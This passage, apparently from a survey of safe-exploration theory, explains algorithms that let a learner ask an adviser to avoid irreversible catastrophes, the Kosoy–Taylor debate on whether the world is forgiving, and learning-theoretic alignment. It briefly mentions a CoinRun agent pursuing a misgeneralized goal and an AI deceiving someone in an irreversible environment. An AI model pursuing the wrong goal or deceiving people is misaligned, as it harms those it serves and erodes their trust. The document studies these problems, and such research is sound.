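The learners in the previous section decide when to ask by weighing explicit models of the whole world, which is infeasible in all but simple settings. People rarely do this. A junior doctor, for example, calls a colleague because a scan looks unlike any they have seen. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes a learner that also asks when a situation is unfamiliar. It records the situations in which it has asked, and asks again when the current one is too far from all of them.

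### Why asking now and then is not enough

In the model, the learner sees an input at each step and either acts or asks the adviser, who shows what they would do. Each action's payoff is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs over T steps is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the adviser's product minus the learner's, both calculated on the inputs the learner sees. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in practice we can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

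Their first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the learner's worst-case regret tends to 1. In that worst case, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe, although the adviser never would. This holds even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows all of them in advance.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1, while the other action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls linearly to 1 − L/(2f) at the centre, where L is the steepest slope allowed in the model. Since both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without a jump in risk. The learner therefore can't use an answer in one section to infer which action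 is safe in another.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. Suppose L is 1 and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. With 10,000 sections, it can ask in at most a tenth of them, so it has to guess on about nine tenths of the inputs. About half of those guesses are wrong, which gives about 450,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of surviving them all is below 0.002 per cent. With only 1,000 sections, the learner could ask once in each and never make a mistake. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that a learner could make one at every step and still survive with a probability of over 60 per cent.

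No single action in this example is particularly dangerous. Many tiny risks together ruin the learner, whereas one press was enough in the two-button problem.

### Local generalization

To do better, the learner needs some way to apply an answer to situations other than the one it asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the adviser's action in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. Describe each state as a list of n numbers, so that two states s and s′ have a distance ‖s − s′‖. Let π^m be the adviser's policy and μ_t(s, a) the payoff of action a in state s at step t. The assumption is that, for some constant L,

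|μ_t(s, π^m(s)) − μ_t(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Both payoffs are for acting in state s, one with the action the adviser would take in s and the other with the action the adviser would take in s′. The adviser may act differently in two neighbouring states, as long as both actions would do about equally well in s. For example, a driver who passes an obstacle on the left in one state and on the right in a nearly identical one satisfies the condition if both sides are clear.

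Local generalization is not enough, because the example with the sections satisfies it. The adviser's policy in that example can be any of 2^f patterns, so no number of answers lets the learner predict the rest. The learner must also know that the adviser's policy comes from a limited class.

A limited class is not enough either. If the payoff is 1 whenever the learner matches the adviser and 0 otherwise, one mistake is fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that avoiding every mistake can be impossible even when the class is simple and the inputs are random. The proof uses the limited class to keep mistakes rare and local generalization to limit the harm from each one.

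### Total regret that goes to zero

Sublinear regret is too weak a goal when the loss is a probability of catastrophe. Suppose a learner runs for T steps and risks catastrophe with probability 1/√T at each one. The risk per step goes to zero as T grows, but when T is 10,000 it is 1 per cent, and the chance of surviving every step is about e⁻¹⁰⁰.

Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for *subconstant* regret, meaning that the total regret over all T steps goes to zero as T grows. The total shrinks because a learner with a longer horizon is more careful from its first step, not because risk disappears during a run. In a one-dimensional problem, their improved algorithm adds a total risk of order T^(−1/4) to the adviser's. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10 per cent over 10,000 steps and 1 per cent over 100 million.

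### How the learner decides when to ask

The improved algorithm comes from the 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics by Plaut and colleagues. The designer chooses a distance ε, within which a state counts as familiar, and a number k of questions to spend on training. At each step, the learner does the following:

1. It predicts which action the adviser would take in the present state, using a standard prediction algorithm.
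2. It searches its record for a state within distance ε in which the adviser took this same action.
3. If it finds one, it takes the predicted action. If not, it asks, does what the adviser does, and adds the state and the action to the record.
4. With probability k/T, it asks the adviser in any case and uses the answer to improve the predictor.

In the second step, the learner needs a similar case in which the adviser took the predicted action. For example, a forager can predict that the adviser would eat a mushroom only if the adviser ate a similar one. Similar mushrooms that the adviser left alone do not count.

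This rule limits the harm from a wrong prediction. If the learner acts on a wrong prediction, the adviser must have taken the same action in a state within ε of the current one. By local generalization, the action then adds at most Lε to the risk. To follow the rule, the learner only has to measure the distance from the current state to the nearest one where the adviser took that action. It doesn't need to know L or how the states are encoded as numbers.

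### The three reductions

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a learner that succeeds at one problem into a learner that succeeds at a harder one.

Some existing predictors make few mistakes if they see the right answer after every prediction. Suppose such a predictor makes at most R(k) mistakes in k rounds. A learner that asks the adviser with probability k/T at each step, and runs the predictor only on the steps when it asks, makes at most (T/k)·R(k) mistakes on average in T steps. The factor T/k appears because a mistake that the original predictor would correct immediately now goes uncorrected for about T/k steps.

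The learner's class of policies must contain the adviser's exact policy because R(k) has to be very small. Otherwise, typical predictors make about √T more mistakes than the best policy in the class, even with constant feedback. The learner would then have to set ε below 1/√T to make the total harm vanish, and in two or more dimensions it could need to ask T or more questions to fill its record.

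With the familiarity check, a limit on the number of mistakes also limits their total harm, because M mistakes add at most LεM to the risk. But the learner has to keep asking the adviser until its record covers the part of the space it visits, which takes at most on the order of (1/ε)ⁿ questions per action.

**From little harm to high reward.** So far the learner has only avoided catastrophe, on inputs that could come from anywhere. In an MDP its actions determine the next state, and it has to collect reward as well. The same algorithm works without any change. To see why, imagine the learner and the adviser starting in the same state and sharing their luck as far as possible, so that they stay together until a mistake separates them. Here local generalization concerns the probabilities of the next state, so each mistake separates the two with probability at most Lε. Once apart, the learner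 may be in a trap and lose up to 1 on every remaining step. With at most 1 more for the immediate cost of each mistake,

regret ≤ M + T · LεM

Plaut and colleagues reach the same kind of bound by splitting regret into the loss from being in worse states than the adviser and the loss from acting worse in those states. They need subconstant regret first because a learner that enters a trap can lose reward on all T steps, so the average loss vanishes only if the total chance of entering a trap also vanishes.

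One example is a one-dimensional problem with a million steps, L = 1, and a class of policies simple enough that a predictor with constant feedback makes at most one mistake. The algorithm sets k to about 32,000 and ε to 0.001. The learner then makes at most about 32 mistakes on average, with at most a 3.2 per cent chance that any of them separates it from the adviser. Its regret is at most about 32,000, or 0.032 per step.

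### The theorem for environments with traps

The theorem allows infinitely many states and any pattern of traps that satisfies its conditions. Nothing resets the learner, and it needs no observations of reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and the adviser's policy belongs to a class Π that the learner knows. Let P(s, a) be the distribution of the next state after action a in state s. The environment must satisfy

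‖P(s, π^m(s)) − P(s, π^m(s′))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

where the left-hand side is the greatest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of states. In addition, one of two conditions has to hold:

- Π has a finite VC dimension d, and the next state is always σ-smooth for some σ above 0.
- Π has a finite Littlestone dimension d.

With k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), Plaut and colleagues then prove that

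regret is of order L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d·log T + 1/σ)

questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[diamⁿ])

Here diam is the greatest distance between any two states that the learner visits. The terms with σ drop out under the Littlestone condition.

Both dimensions measure how varied a class of policies is. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of states for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible predictor by picking the states one by one. Suppose the adviser brakes whenever a single reading exceeds a threshold that the learner does not know. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of 1, because no policy in it brakes at a low reading and drives on at a higher one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because the opponent can always pick a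 reading in the middle of the range where the threshold could still lie and declare the prediction wrong.

Smoothness takes that power away from the opponent. The next state is *σ-smooth* if no set of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution. A single state can still be a trap if the baseline gives it enough weight. But if each state follows with certainty from the last and the learner keeps reaching new ones, no fixed σ works. The class of policies then has to meet the stricter Littlestone condition. (For more than two actions, the learner can run a separate yes-or-no predictor for each.)

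The 2024 paper had left open whether such an algorithm exists. Its own method dealt only with avoiding catastrophe and needed on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions. For one dimension and a million steps, that is 100,000 questions, compared with about 32,000 for the new method.

### The cost of dimension

Both bounds are sublinear for every n, but only just when n is large. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

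| Dimension n | Questions in a million steps | Share of steps | Share over a trillion steps | Horizon at which the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 1% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 28% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 930,000 | 93% | 87% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The bound on regret per step shrinks at the same rate as the share of steps on which the learner asks. With ten dimensions, a learner that runs for a trillion steps may have to ask on more than a quarter of them, and it could still lose more than a quarter of the reward without violating its guarantee. The factor diamⁿ can make this worse, since in ten dimensions it rises from 1 to 1,024 if the states the learner visits lie up to 2 apart instead of 1.

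This difficulty arises mainly because a space with many dimensions has room for a great many states that are far from one another, rather than because of traps. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for environments that have infinitely many states but where every mistake is recoverable. A designer could reduce the number of questions by giving the learner a record of the adviser's past decisions, which the present algorithm starts without.

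### The adviser as the standard

Regret in these theorems compares the learner with its adviser, not with the informed optimal policy. If the adviser earns 0.7 per step and the best policy would earn 0.9, a learner with no regret by this definition still earns 0.2 less per step than the best policy, forever. In the two-button problem, if the adviser presses the wrong button, the learner does too and loses everything, but it still has no regret under this definition.

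Mentee and Kosoy's learner can surpass their advisers because they also learn from their own experience which actions earn reward. The learner of Plaut and colleagues does not use its rewards, so it cannot discover that the adviser is wasting time.

One advantage of ignoring rewards is that the same run satisfies the bound for every reward function, because the learner's behavior doesn't depend on the reward function. Kosoy's theorem also covers only finitely many states, where a learner with a long enough horizon could simply ask the adviser once in each.

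For the most dangerous applications, matching a good adviser may be enough. Plaut and colleagues think that such applications should have an adviser who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such adviser exists. This rule is reasonable for surgery, but less helpful for tasks that people want to give to a machine because nobody does them well.

### Trial runs instead of advice

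*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) lets the learner request trial runs, called *roll-outs*, instead of advice. The learner specifies a policy, and an outside source reports the result of running it from the current state. In the two-button problem, a one-step roll-out serves as the harmless test described earlier. Roll-outs require a simulator or an expendable copy of the system, but not an expert who knows what to do.

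Their algorithm achieves what they call *active regret* of order √T in a large class of MDPs with traps, and requests only about log T steps of trial runs. In experiments on small grids, it did better than two optimistic algorithms, UCRL and R-Max.

These rates look far better than those in the table above, but they omit the bound's dependence on γ*, a parameter of the environment that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues object that, in the worst case, this dependence makes both the regret and the number of trial runs linear in T. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of states, so it gives no guarantee when that number is infinite. The method suits an engineer who has an accurate simulator and a modest number of states, and knows that no single action is too harmful.

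### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

The theorem for infinitely many states assumes that the learner measures distances perfectly and that these distances reflect what matters. The mushrooms in the California outbreak show how strong these assumptions are. If distance measures visual similarity, an edible mushroom and a deadly one can be almost the same state. An adviser would eat one and leave the other, so copying the decision for the wrong mushroom could be fatal. Local generalization then holds only with a very large L. In one dimension, raising L from 1 to 1,000 multiplies the horizon needed for a given guarantee by 10¹².

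Plaut and colleagues reply that if the risk of cancer rose abruptly for spots larger than 3 mm on an X-ray, a suitable encoding would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart, even though they are close in size. They add that the learner need not construct this encoding, since it only has to detect that a case is unfamiliar. But a detector that relies on appearance would have classed the mushrooms as familiar to the man who had eaten similar ones in Mexico. Somebody who knows which differences are dangerous has to build that knowledge into the measure of distance, so the method moves part of the adviser's job to the designer.

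Experiments with the video game CoinRun suggest that the difficulty is practical too. In the game, a program has to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learns to run to the right. When researchers move the coin elsewhere, the program often runs past it.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a trained program could ask an expert program what to do next. It asked when the probability of its own most likely action fell below a threshold, such as the 20th percentile of its values in training. This always did better than never asking, even when the program asked very rarely. However, the program often detected a problem only after it had gone wrong, and then asked repeatedly. If the mistake had been irreversible, the expert's help would have come too late.

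In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut summarises a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, in which the expert takes over for the rest of the level once the program asks for help. Two simple rules for when to ask did best. One again uses the probability of the most likely action, and the other asks at random with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors usually handle.

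The random rule works because the longer the program has been playing a level, the more likely it is both to have missed the coin and to have called for help. Late help is still useful in CoinRun, where running to the wrong place does no damage, but it cannot rescue a program from a trap. Plaut calls the success of all the methods moderate at best and suggests a version of the game in which the program dies if it pursues the wrong goal. That version would be a much better test of the theory.

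### When no adviser is available

A learner that cannot ask an adviser may still be able to abstain. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner either abstains or commits, and it is given one familiar point where committing is worthwhile. Their algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around that point and divides it into small cells. It abstains outside the ball and commits inside it unless earlier results from the same cell show that committing there is harmful.

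For a million steps, the radius is about 14. Because the reward can fall only at a limited rate with distance, a mistake inside the ball loses a bounded amount of reward, so the learner can tolerate the mistake and learn from it. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, plus the expected number of inputs outside the ball. This sum is sublinear in T for every such distribution.

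The guarantee fails when every input is far from the familiar point. Liaw and Plaut consider inputs at distance T from it, where committing might gain 1 each time or lose about LT at once. A learner that never commits may forgo T in total, and one that commits even once may lose about LT, so worst-case regret is linear in T either way. This is close to the two-button problem with a safe third action.

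In a related 2025 experiment, Bonagiri and colleagues gave language models the option to quit. They ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers, and an automatic evaluator scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Plaut reports that instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. The experiment didn't compare these results with a general instruction to be careful, so it doesn't show that quitting itself caused the safety gains.

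Abstaining helps only if it is safe and leaves the learner's options open. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable at every horizon, because any single loss is finite and becomes negligible per step over a long enough run. They suggest using inescapable trap states to model errors that no amount of time can repair.

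## Is the real world forgiving enough to learn in?

An adviser who knows which actions are safe must have learned this somewhere. Children learn it from their parents, who learned it from earlier generations, and natural selection has built some of it into human genes. In her 2018 research agenda, Kosoy pointed out that this chain cannot go back forever. Humanity as a whole had no adviser, yet it has not fallen into a fatal trap. Kosoy suspected that this is because the world is forgiving in some way that mathematicians could define. Jessica Taylor disagreed and thought that people avoid disasters by reasoning from what they know.

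### Why Kosoy expects the world to be favourable

Kosoy's argument starts from the breadth of human intelligence. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her later account of the programme, notes that evolution selected people for tasks such as gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible worlds, but this doesn't explain why it should do well in the actual one. A guarantee that it does well in every world of some natural class would explain it. Traps rule out such a guarantee for the class of all computable environments, so Kosoy looks for a narrower class that includes our world.

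Kosoy's first hypothesis is that a small group can hardly ever ruin all of humanity, and that large numbers of people rarely try the same untested thing at once. A forager who eats a deadly mushroom dies, but the others see what happened. Human history then roughly resembles learning with resets, in which each life is an episode and a fatal mistake ends only one episode. Kosoy remarked that this is a bad sign for humanity's chances of surviving AI, though she later called the remark very speculative.

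She proposed to formalise the idea by limiting how far a learner may depart from a baseline, such as ordinary human behaviour. Suppose the baseline leads into a trap with probability ε over some period. If the learner makes no course of events more than k times as likely as the baseline does, its probability of entering a trap over that period is at most kε. If ε is 1 in 100,000 and k is 100, the learner's probability is at most 1 in 1,000.

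The same limit restricts what the learner can achieve. If a useful plan has 20 steps and the baseline would take each one with probability 1/2, the baseline completes the plan about once in a million attempts. A learner with k = 100 can complete it at most about once in 10,000 attempts. The world is safe for this learner only as long as the learner doesn't pursue anything unusual very effectively.

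### Exploring one layer at a time

Kosoy's second hypothesis allows for more ambitious learners. She describes evolution, humanity as a whole, and individuals or small groups as successive learners, perhaps followed by artificial general intelligence. Each inherits what the previous one found out and pursues its goals more effectively. The formal version is a sequence of learning algorithms A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each more powerful than the last, for instance because it has more computing power. The environment has to meet these conditions:

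1. A₀ falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ per step.
2. A₀ runs for T₀ steps, few enough that ε₀T₀ is much smaller than 1. A₁ then takes over, using everything A₀ observed, and falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₁.
3. The same holds for A₂ after A₁, and for every later algorithm.

The sequence can also describe one agent that becomes bolder as it learns. In either case, the environment may contain terrible traps as long as the learner can recognise them by the time it can reach them.

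The two-button problem with a safe waiting action fails the second condition. A learner that only waits never enters a trap, but it passes on no information about the buttons, so a successor that presses one is ruined half the time. If the first learner also has a harmless test that reveals the good button, its successor can press it safely and the condition holds.

The table shows how the risks could add up over three stages, using invented figures that give each stage a 1 per cent chance of ruin.

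| Stage | Length in years | Risk of ruin per year | Risk over the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution before humans | 4 billion | 1 in 400 billion | 1% |
| Humans before modern science | 300,000 | 1 in 30 million | 1% |
| Modern science | 400 | 1 in 40,000 | 1% |

The yearly risk rises by a factor of ten million between the first stage and the last, but the risk per stage stays the same because later learners need less time. The total risk still grows with each stage, reaching about 10 per cent after ten stages and 63 per cent after a hundred. A long sequence is safe only if the risk per stage falls. For example, if it starts at 1 per cent and halves each time, the total stays below 2 per cent.

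These conditions don't yet give vanishing regret, because a fixed 2 per cent chance of ruin can still add 0.02 to the expected regret per step at every horizon. That chance would have to fall as the horizon grows.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes a stricter version, the *expanding safety envelope*. The learner starts with at least one action that it knows to be safe in every state it can reach by safe actions. It explores using only actions it knows to be safe, and its observations may show that others are safe. It adds those and explores again until it finds no new safe actions.

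For example, suppose the two buttons are in a room next to a corridor that is safe to enter under every hypothesis. If a wiring diagram hangs in the corridor, the learner reads it, rules out one environment and adds the good button to its safe actions. If the wall is bare, the learner never presses either button. This still satisfies the guarantee, because the benchmark is the best policy that uses only actions the learner could have discovered to be safe.

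Kosoy argues that, given a list of small MDPs with the safe actions marked, a computer could efficiently check whether this procedure leads to an optimal policy, even though checking learnability in general is NP-hard. Her main reservation is that with a rich prior, a learner can discover new safe actions only approximately. It will usually still assign a little probability to some hypothesis under which the next action is fatal, so it has to tolerate some risk or stop expanding its set of safe actions.

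### Why Taylor puts thinking before learning

Taylor's first objection was that people avoid traps by thinking, not just by learning. People restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, and have avoided nuclear war partly through mutual deterrence. They did not try out either disaster first. Taylor accepted that the principles of good thinking can be learned, but argued that they generalise better than learning theory can prove.

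Part of this disagreement was about the word "learning", which Kosoy uses to mean only that the agent doesn't know its environment at the start. The two-button proof applies to any such agent, including one that reasons or builds scientific models. Taylor's point therefore doesn't remove the need for an assumption about the world, and Taylor agreed that thinking requires one.

Taylor replaced Kosoy's optimistic prior with a list of specific features of the world that help people avoid traps. Physical laws are the same everywhere and act locally, so an action directly affects only what is nearby. Most predictable effects fade, as when motion turns into heat. Small systems often resemble large ones, so a city can serve as a model of a nation. When a small change does have large, predictable effects, as in a computer, someone has often built and maintained the system and may understand it.

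Kosoy replied that locality, fading effects and the presence of many agents amount to a special case of her hypothesis. In her view, together they make the world effectively reversible for the human species, provided nobody optimises too hard. A steady energy source such as the sun lets people rebuild what they break, even though nothing macroscopic is strictly reversible. She would also allow permanent damage if it stays local and leaves enough space undamaged.

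They disagreed more deeply about what a theory of intelligence should guarantee. Taylor thought guarantees over a broad class of environments suit bounded problems but not steering a civilisation. Taylor didn't expect our world to be forgiving, so an algorithm that is safe only in forgiving worlds would be unsafe in ours. Taylor therefore preferred a fixed prior, and thought an evolved agent does well with one because evolution tried many simple priors and kept those that worked.

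Selection can explain why people have a good prior only if there was a good one to find, as Taylor conceded. A computationally unlimited agent could start out with the laws of physics, if these are simple enough, but no similar argument covers an agent with limited computing power. It is a fact about our world that a simple prior works for such agents, and Bayesian theory doesn't explain why. The need for an explanation gives Kosoy's project a purpose even for someone who rejects her guarantees.

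An evolved prior also fits best in the environment where it evolved. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* discusses what happens when people rapidly change an animal's food, predators or habitat. The animal can then fall into a "trap", meaning that its established responses lead it to choose badly, and such traps can devastate whole populations. The paper considers how animals might learn their way out, for instance by sampling alternatives or reversing what they learned before, but an animal can do this only if it survives its first mistakes.

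Plants pose a similar problem for people. No visible feature marks all poisonous plants, so evolution could not have equipped people with a simple rule such as avoiding white flowers. They have to learn from one another which plants are safe. An evolved readiness to trust others can be more useful than any innate list of dangers, but people can learn this way only what somebody has already found out.

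### The ozone layer

Kosoy replied to the CFC example that, as far as she knew, people acted only once some damage was apparent. The record only partly supports this. Manufacturers had sold CFCs since the 1930s as safe replacements for toxic or flammable refrigerants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would rise to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. British scientists did not report the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985, and governments agreed on binding international limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later.

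Scientists therefore recognized the danger before the damage was visible, as Taylor held, though the global treaty came after it. They relied on chemical reactions they could study safely in a laboratory and assumed that chlorine behaves the same way in the stratosphere. This is close to what Kosoy's layered condition requires, since safe observations revealed a danger that nobody had yet seen.

But the warning came more than forty years after the first sales. People had used CFCs long before they could judge the risk, and they escaped the worst because the damage built up slowly and can be repaired. The two main CFCs stay in the atmosphere for roughly 50 and 100 years, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover around the 2060s. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen later pointed out that bromine destroys far more ozone per atom than the chlorine in CFCs. He argued that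 if industry had chosen bromine compounds instead, the world could have faced a catastrophic ozone hole in the 1970s, before anyone was prepared for it. Good thinking limited the damage from CFCs, but people had enough time for it only because industry had chosen the less destructive chemical.

### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is a harder case for the hypothesis that small groups cannot ruin everyone. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had passed the warning on as genuine. Still, since the superpowers built large arsenals, a handful of people have been able to start a war that could kill a large share of humanity.

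Taylor added that people can't fully explore their present level, because that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence and nuclear winter. Kosoy replied that her condition rules out such experiments, because people already know enough from earlier levels to avoid them. They have seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and climate scientists can use what they know about volcanoes and large fires to estimate the effects of smoke from a nuclear war.

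Her reply explains why nobody needs to start a nuclear war to learn that it would be terrible, but not how to prevent one. Deterrence depends on how frightened leaders and their officers behave in a crisis, and earlier experience offers little safe evidence about that. Taylor's view that avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought fits this case better, although the false alarm of 1983 suggests luck has mattered too.

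### Extinct species

Kosoy also asked why no gene sequence in billions of years had destroyed all life, and could see almost no explanation except that large-scale destruction is difficult. Taylor objected that most species have died out, and biologists estimate that more than 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct. Both observations are true, but Kosoy's treats life as a whole as the learner, while Taylor's treats each species as one. Life survives the loss of a species, much as humanity survives the death of a forager, but the species cannot recover.

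Microbes also changed the whole planet about 2.4 billion years ago, when the oxygen they produced began to build up in the atmosphere. The oxygen was poisonous to many organisms of the time and may have helped cause a severe ice age. Life recovered and later flourished on the oxygen, which favours Kosoy's hypothesis for life as a whole.

Whether the world is forgiving depends on whose losses count. For people deciding what risks to take, the survival of life as a whole is the wrong standard. Taylor would not accept an outcome in which 99 per cent of humans died, even if the survivors could rebuild, or one in which humans died out and another intelligent species evolved. Evolution could proceed by trial and error because life continued when a species died out, so its long record gives little reassurance about any particular species.

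### Dangerous experiments

Kosoy's best case for optimism comes from early science. The first people to experiment with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably knew too little physics to be sure that they would not destroy the world. They went ahead anyway, and it turned out well, though some of them died. In 1753 lightning killed Georg Wilhelm Richmann in St Petersburg while he was trying to measure atmospheric electricity. Others could learn from his death even though he could not, as Kosoy's comparison with episodes would predict.

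There was also a better reason than general optimism to go ahead with early electrical experiments, because lightning strikes the Earth many times a minute with far more energy than any eighteenth-century apparatus could store. A weaker version of something that happens constantly in nature has, in effect, already been tried. This argument doesn't apply when people create something new, such as large amounts of CFCs.

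The atomic bomb was new in this sense. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that it might start a fusion reaction that spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was practically impossible, because the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. The first test followed in July 1945. A trial run could not have settled the question safely, so the case supports Taylor. Still, the calculation depended on experience from a safer layer, since physicists had studied nuclear reactions on a tiny scale in laboratories.

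Calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release about 6 megatons. It released 15, because they had overlooked how much one form of lithium would contribute. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. If an error of this size had hidden a real danger in the earlier calculation about the atmosphere, nobody would have had a chance to correct it.

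Physicists discussed whether the Bevalac, a Californian accelerator that began colliding heavy nuclei in the 1970s, might create a dense form of matter that would keep growing. This was before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in New York in 2000, which Kosoy thought was the first experiment, apart from the Manhattan Project, to raise serious worries. The correction doesn't affect her main point that people raised such fears only once they knew enough physics to name a specific danger. But until then, the ignorance that kept people from seeing dangers also kept them from proving that there were none.

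### What survival proves

All these cases have the same weakness as evidence, which is that only survivors can look back. Suppose humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each century in a forgiving world, and a 20 per cent chance in a harsh one. Its chance of surviving ten centuries is then 99 per cent in the forgiving world and 11 per cent in the harsh one. Someone who initially thought the two worlds equally likely, and who updated in the ordinary way on humanity's survival, would now be about 90 per cent confident of living in the forgiving one.

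The objection is that nobody could have observed the other outcome. In either world, anyone who looks back after ten centuries finds that humanity survived, so on this view the probability stays at 50 per cent. Those who disagree imagine a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. They argue that the prisoner could not have observed being dead, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Philosophers have not settled which reasoning applies to the survival of a species.

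Even if human survival counts fully as evidence of safety, it is weak evidence about recent dangers, because people have been able to do the most damage for only a short time. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 0.1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving this long would be only about 5 per cent, so the long-run risk was probably below 0.1 per cent. By the same standard, the 81 years since 1945 rule out only a yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe above about 3.6 per cent.

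Better evidence comes from disasters that would have left someone to observe them. The Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays with more energy than colliders produce, and people could still exist if it had been destroyed. Survivors can also observe extinct species, accidents such as the Castle Bravo nuclear test, and false alarms such as the Soviet missile warning in 1983. This evidence suggests that there are few ways to destroy a planet by accident under known physics, but that humanity has relied on luck in handling its own weapons.

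### What would settle the dispute

To prove Kosoy right, someone would have to find a condition on environments that is natural, true of our world and sufficient for learning. Recoverability is sufficient, but it doesn't hold in our world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of jumping off a cliff. Kosoy also warned against a condition that is true by definition. Any learnable class meets the requirement that some baseline policy avoids traps, because its own learning algorithm can serve as the baseline. The requirement is informative only if the baseline must also be simple in some way, for instance by taking little compute.

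Taylor's physical features are natural and seem to be true, but they are not sufficient. An engineer could build the two-button problem in our world by sealing a bomb in a box with two identical buttons, one of which sets it off. The laws of physics would be just as local and uniform whichever button that was. The learner may be able to ask the engineer which button is safe, but natural systems such as the ozone layer have no builder to ask.

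Kosoy also considered assuming that the world follows *analytic* functions, smooth functions whose exact values on any small interval determine them everywhere. A learner could then, in principle, infer what happens in a dangerous region from observations in a safe one. But real measurements have errors. For example, the analytic function e^(50(x−1)) stays below one part in 70 billion for every x up to 0.5, then climbs to 1 at x = 1. A learner that explored only up to 0.5 could not distinguish this function from zero with any ordinary instrument.

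The layered condition is the most promising candidate, because it allows traps and matches how scientists predicted the damage from CFCs. It is still partly a condition on the learner, since what A₁ can infer from A₀'s observations depends on A₁'s prior. Someone would have to specify that prior without building in the answers, and then show that the risk at each new layer is small. Without such a result, Taylor's position is safer to act on, because a guarantee that holds only in forgiving worlds gives no protection if ours is harsh.

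## What the result means for learning-theoretic alignment

Kosoy wants to know which worlds are learnable because her approach to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, depends on regret bounds. She set out the approach in 2018 and updated it in 2023 in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. It aims for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let engineers prove a particular AI design safe. She wants proofs because humanity may get only one attempt at building a very capable AI, so nobody could rely on fixing the design afterwards.

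### Two aims that need a regret bound

The programme's first aim is to define intelligence, which Kosoy takes to be the ability to pursue goals effectively in an environment the agent does not fully know. A regret bound over a broad class of environments would make this definition precise. We could also use it to work out how much experience an agent needs, and so whether, for instance, it could learn human values in a practical amount of time.

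The other aim is to prove alignment. The reward in a regret bound need not be a signal that the AI receives. It can be any function of what happens, including how good the outcome is by a person's own values. Suppose the informed optimal policy is worth 0.9 per step by those values and the AI's regret is at most 0.009 per step. The probability that the AI's first action destroys everything is then at most 1 per cent. (The same bound would allow a certain catastrophe in the last 1 per cent of the horizon, so the horizon has to reach well beyond the period people care about.)

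Traps make it harder to use regret bounds to define intelligence or to guarantee alignment. No agent has vanishing regret in all computable environments, so no agent would count as intelligent under a definition that required it. The best worst-case regret bound in the two-button problem is 0.5 per step, which is a weak guarantee for alignment because it allows a 50% chance of ruin.

The difficulty is worse when the environment contains other agents, because they remember what the AI has done. Someone it has deceived once may never trust it again. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that the environment is irreversible by design if the AI cannot erase such memories, and that ordinary learning theory fails in other ways if it can.

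### Destruction and corruption as traps

Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that nothing in the environment can change the learner's program. This assumption fails for a robot, because someone could break into its computer and rewrite the software. Kosoy models any event that destroys or rewrites the agent as a move into a state it can never leave. The reward in that state is the expected value of the world continuing without the agent.

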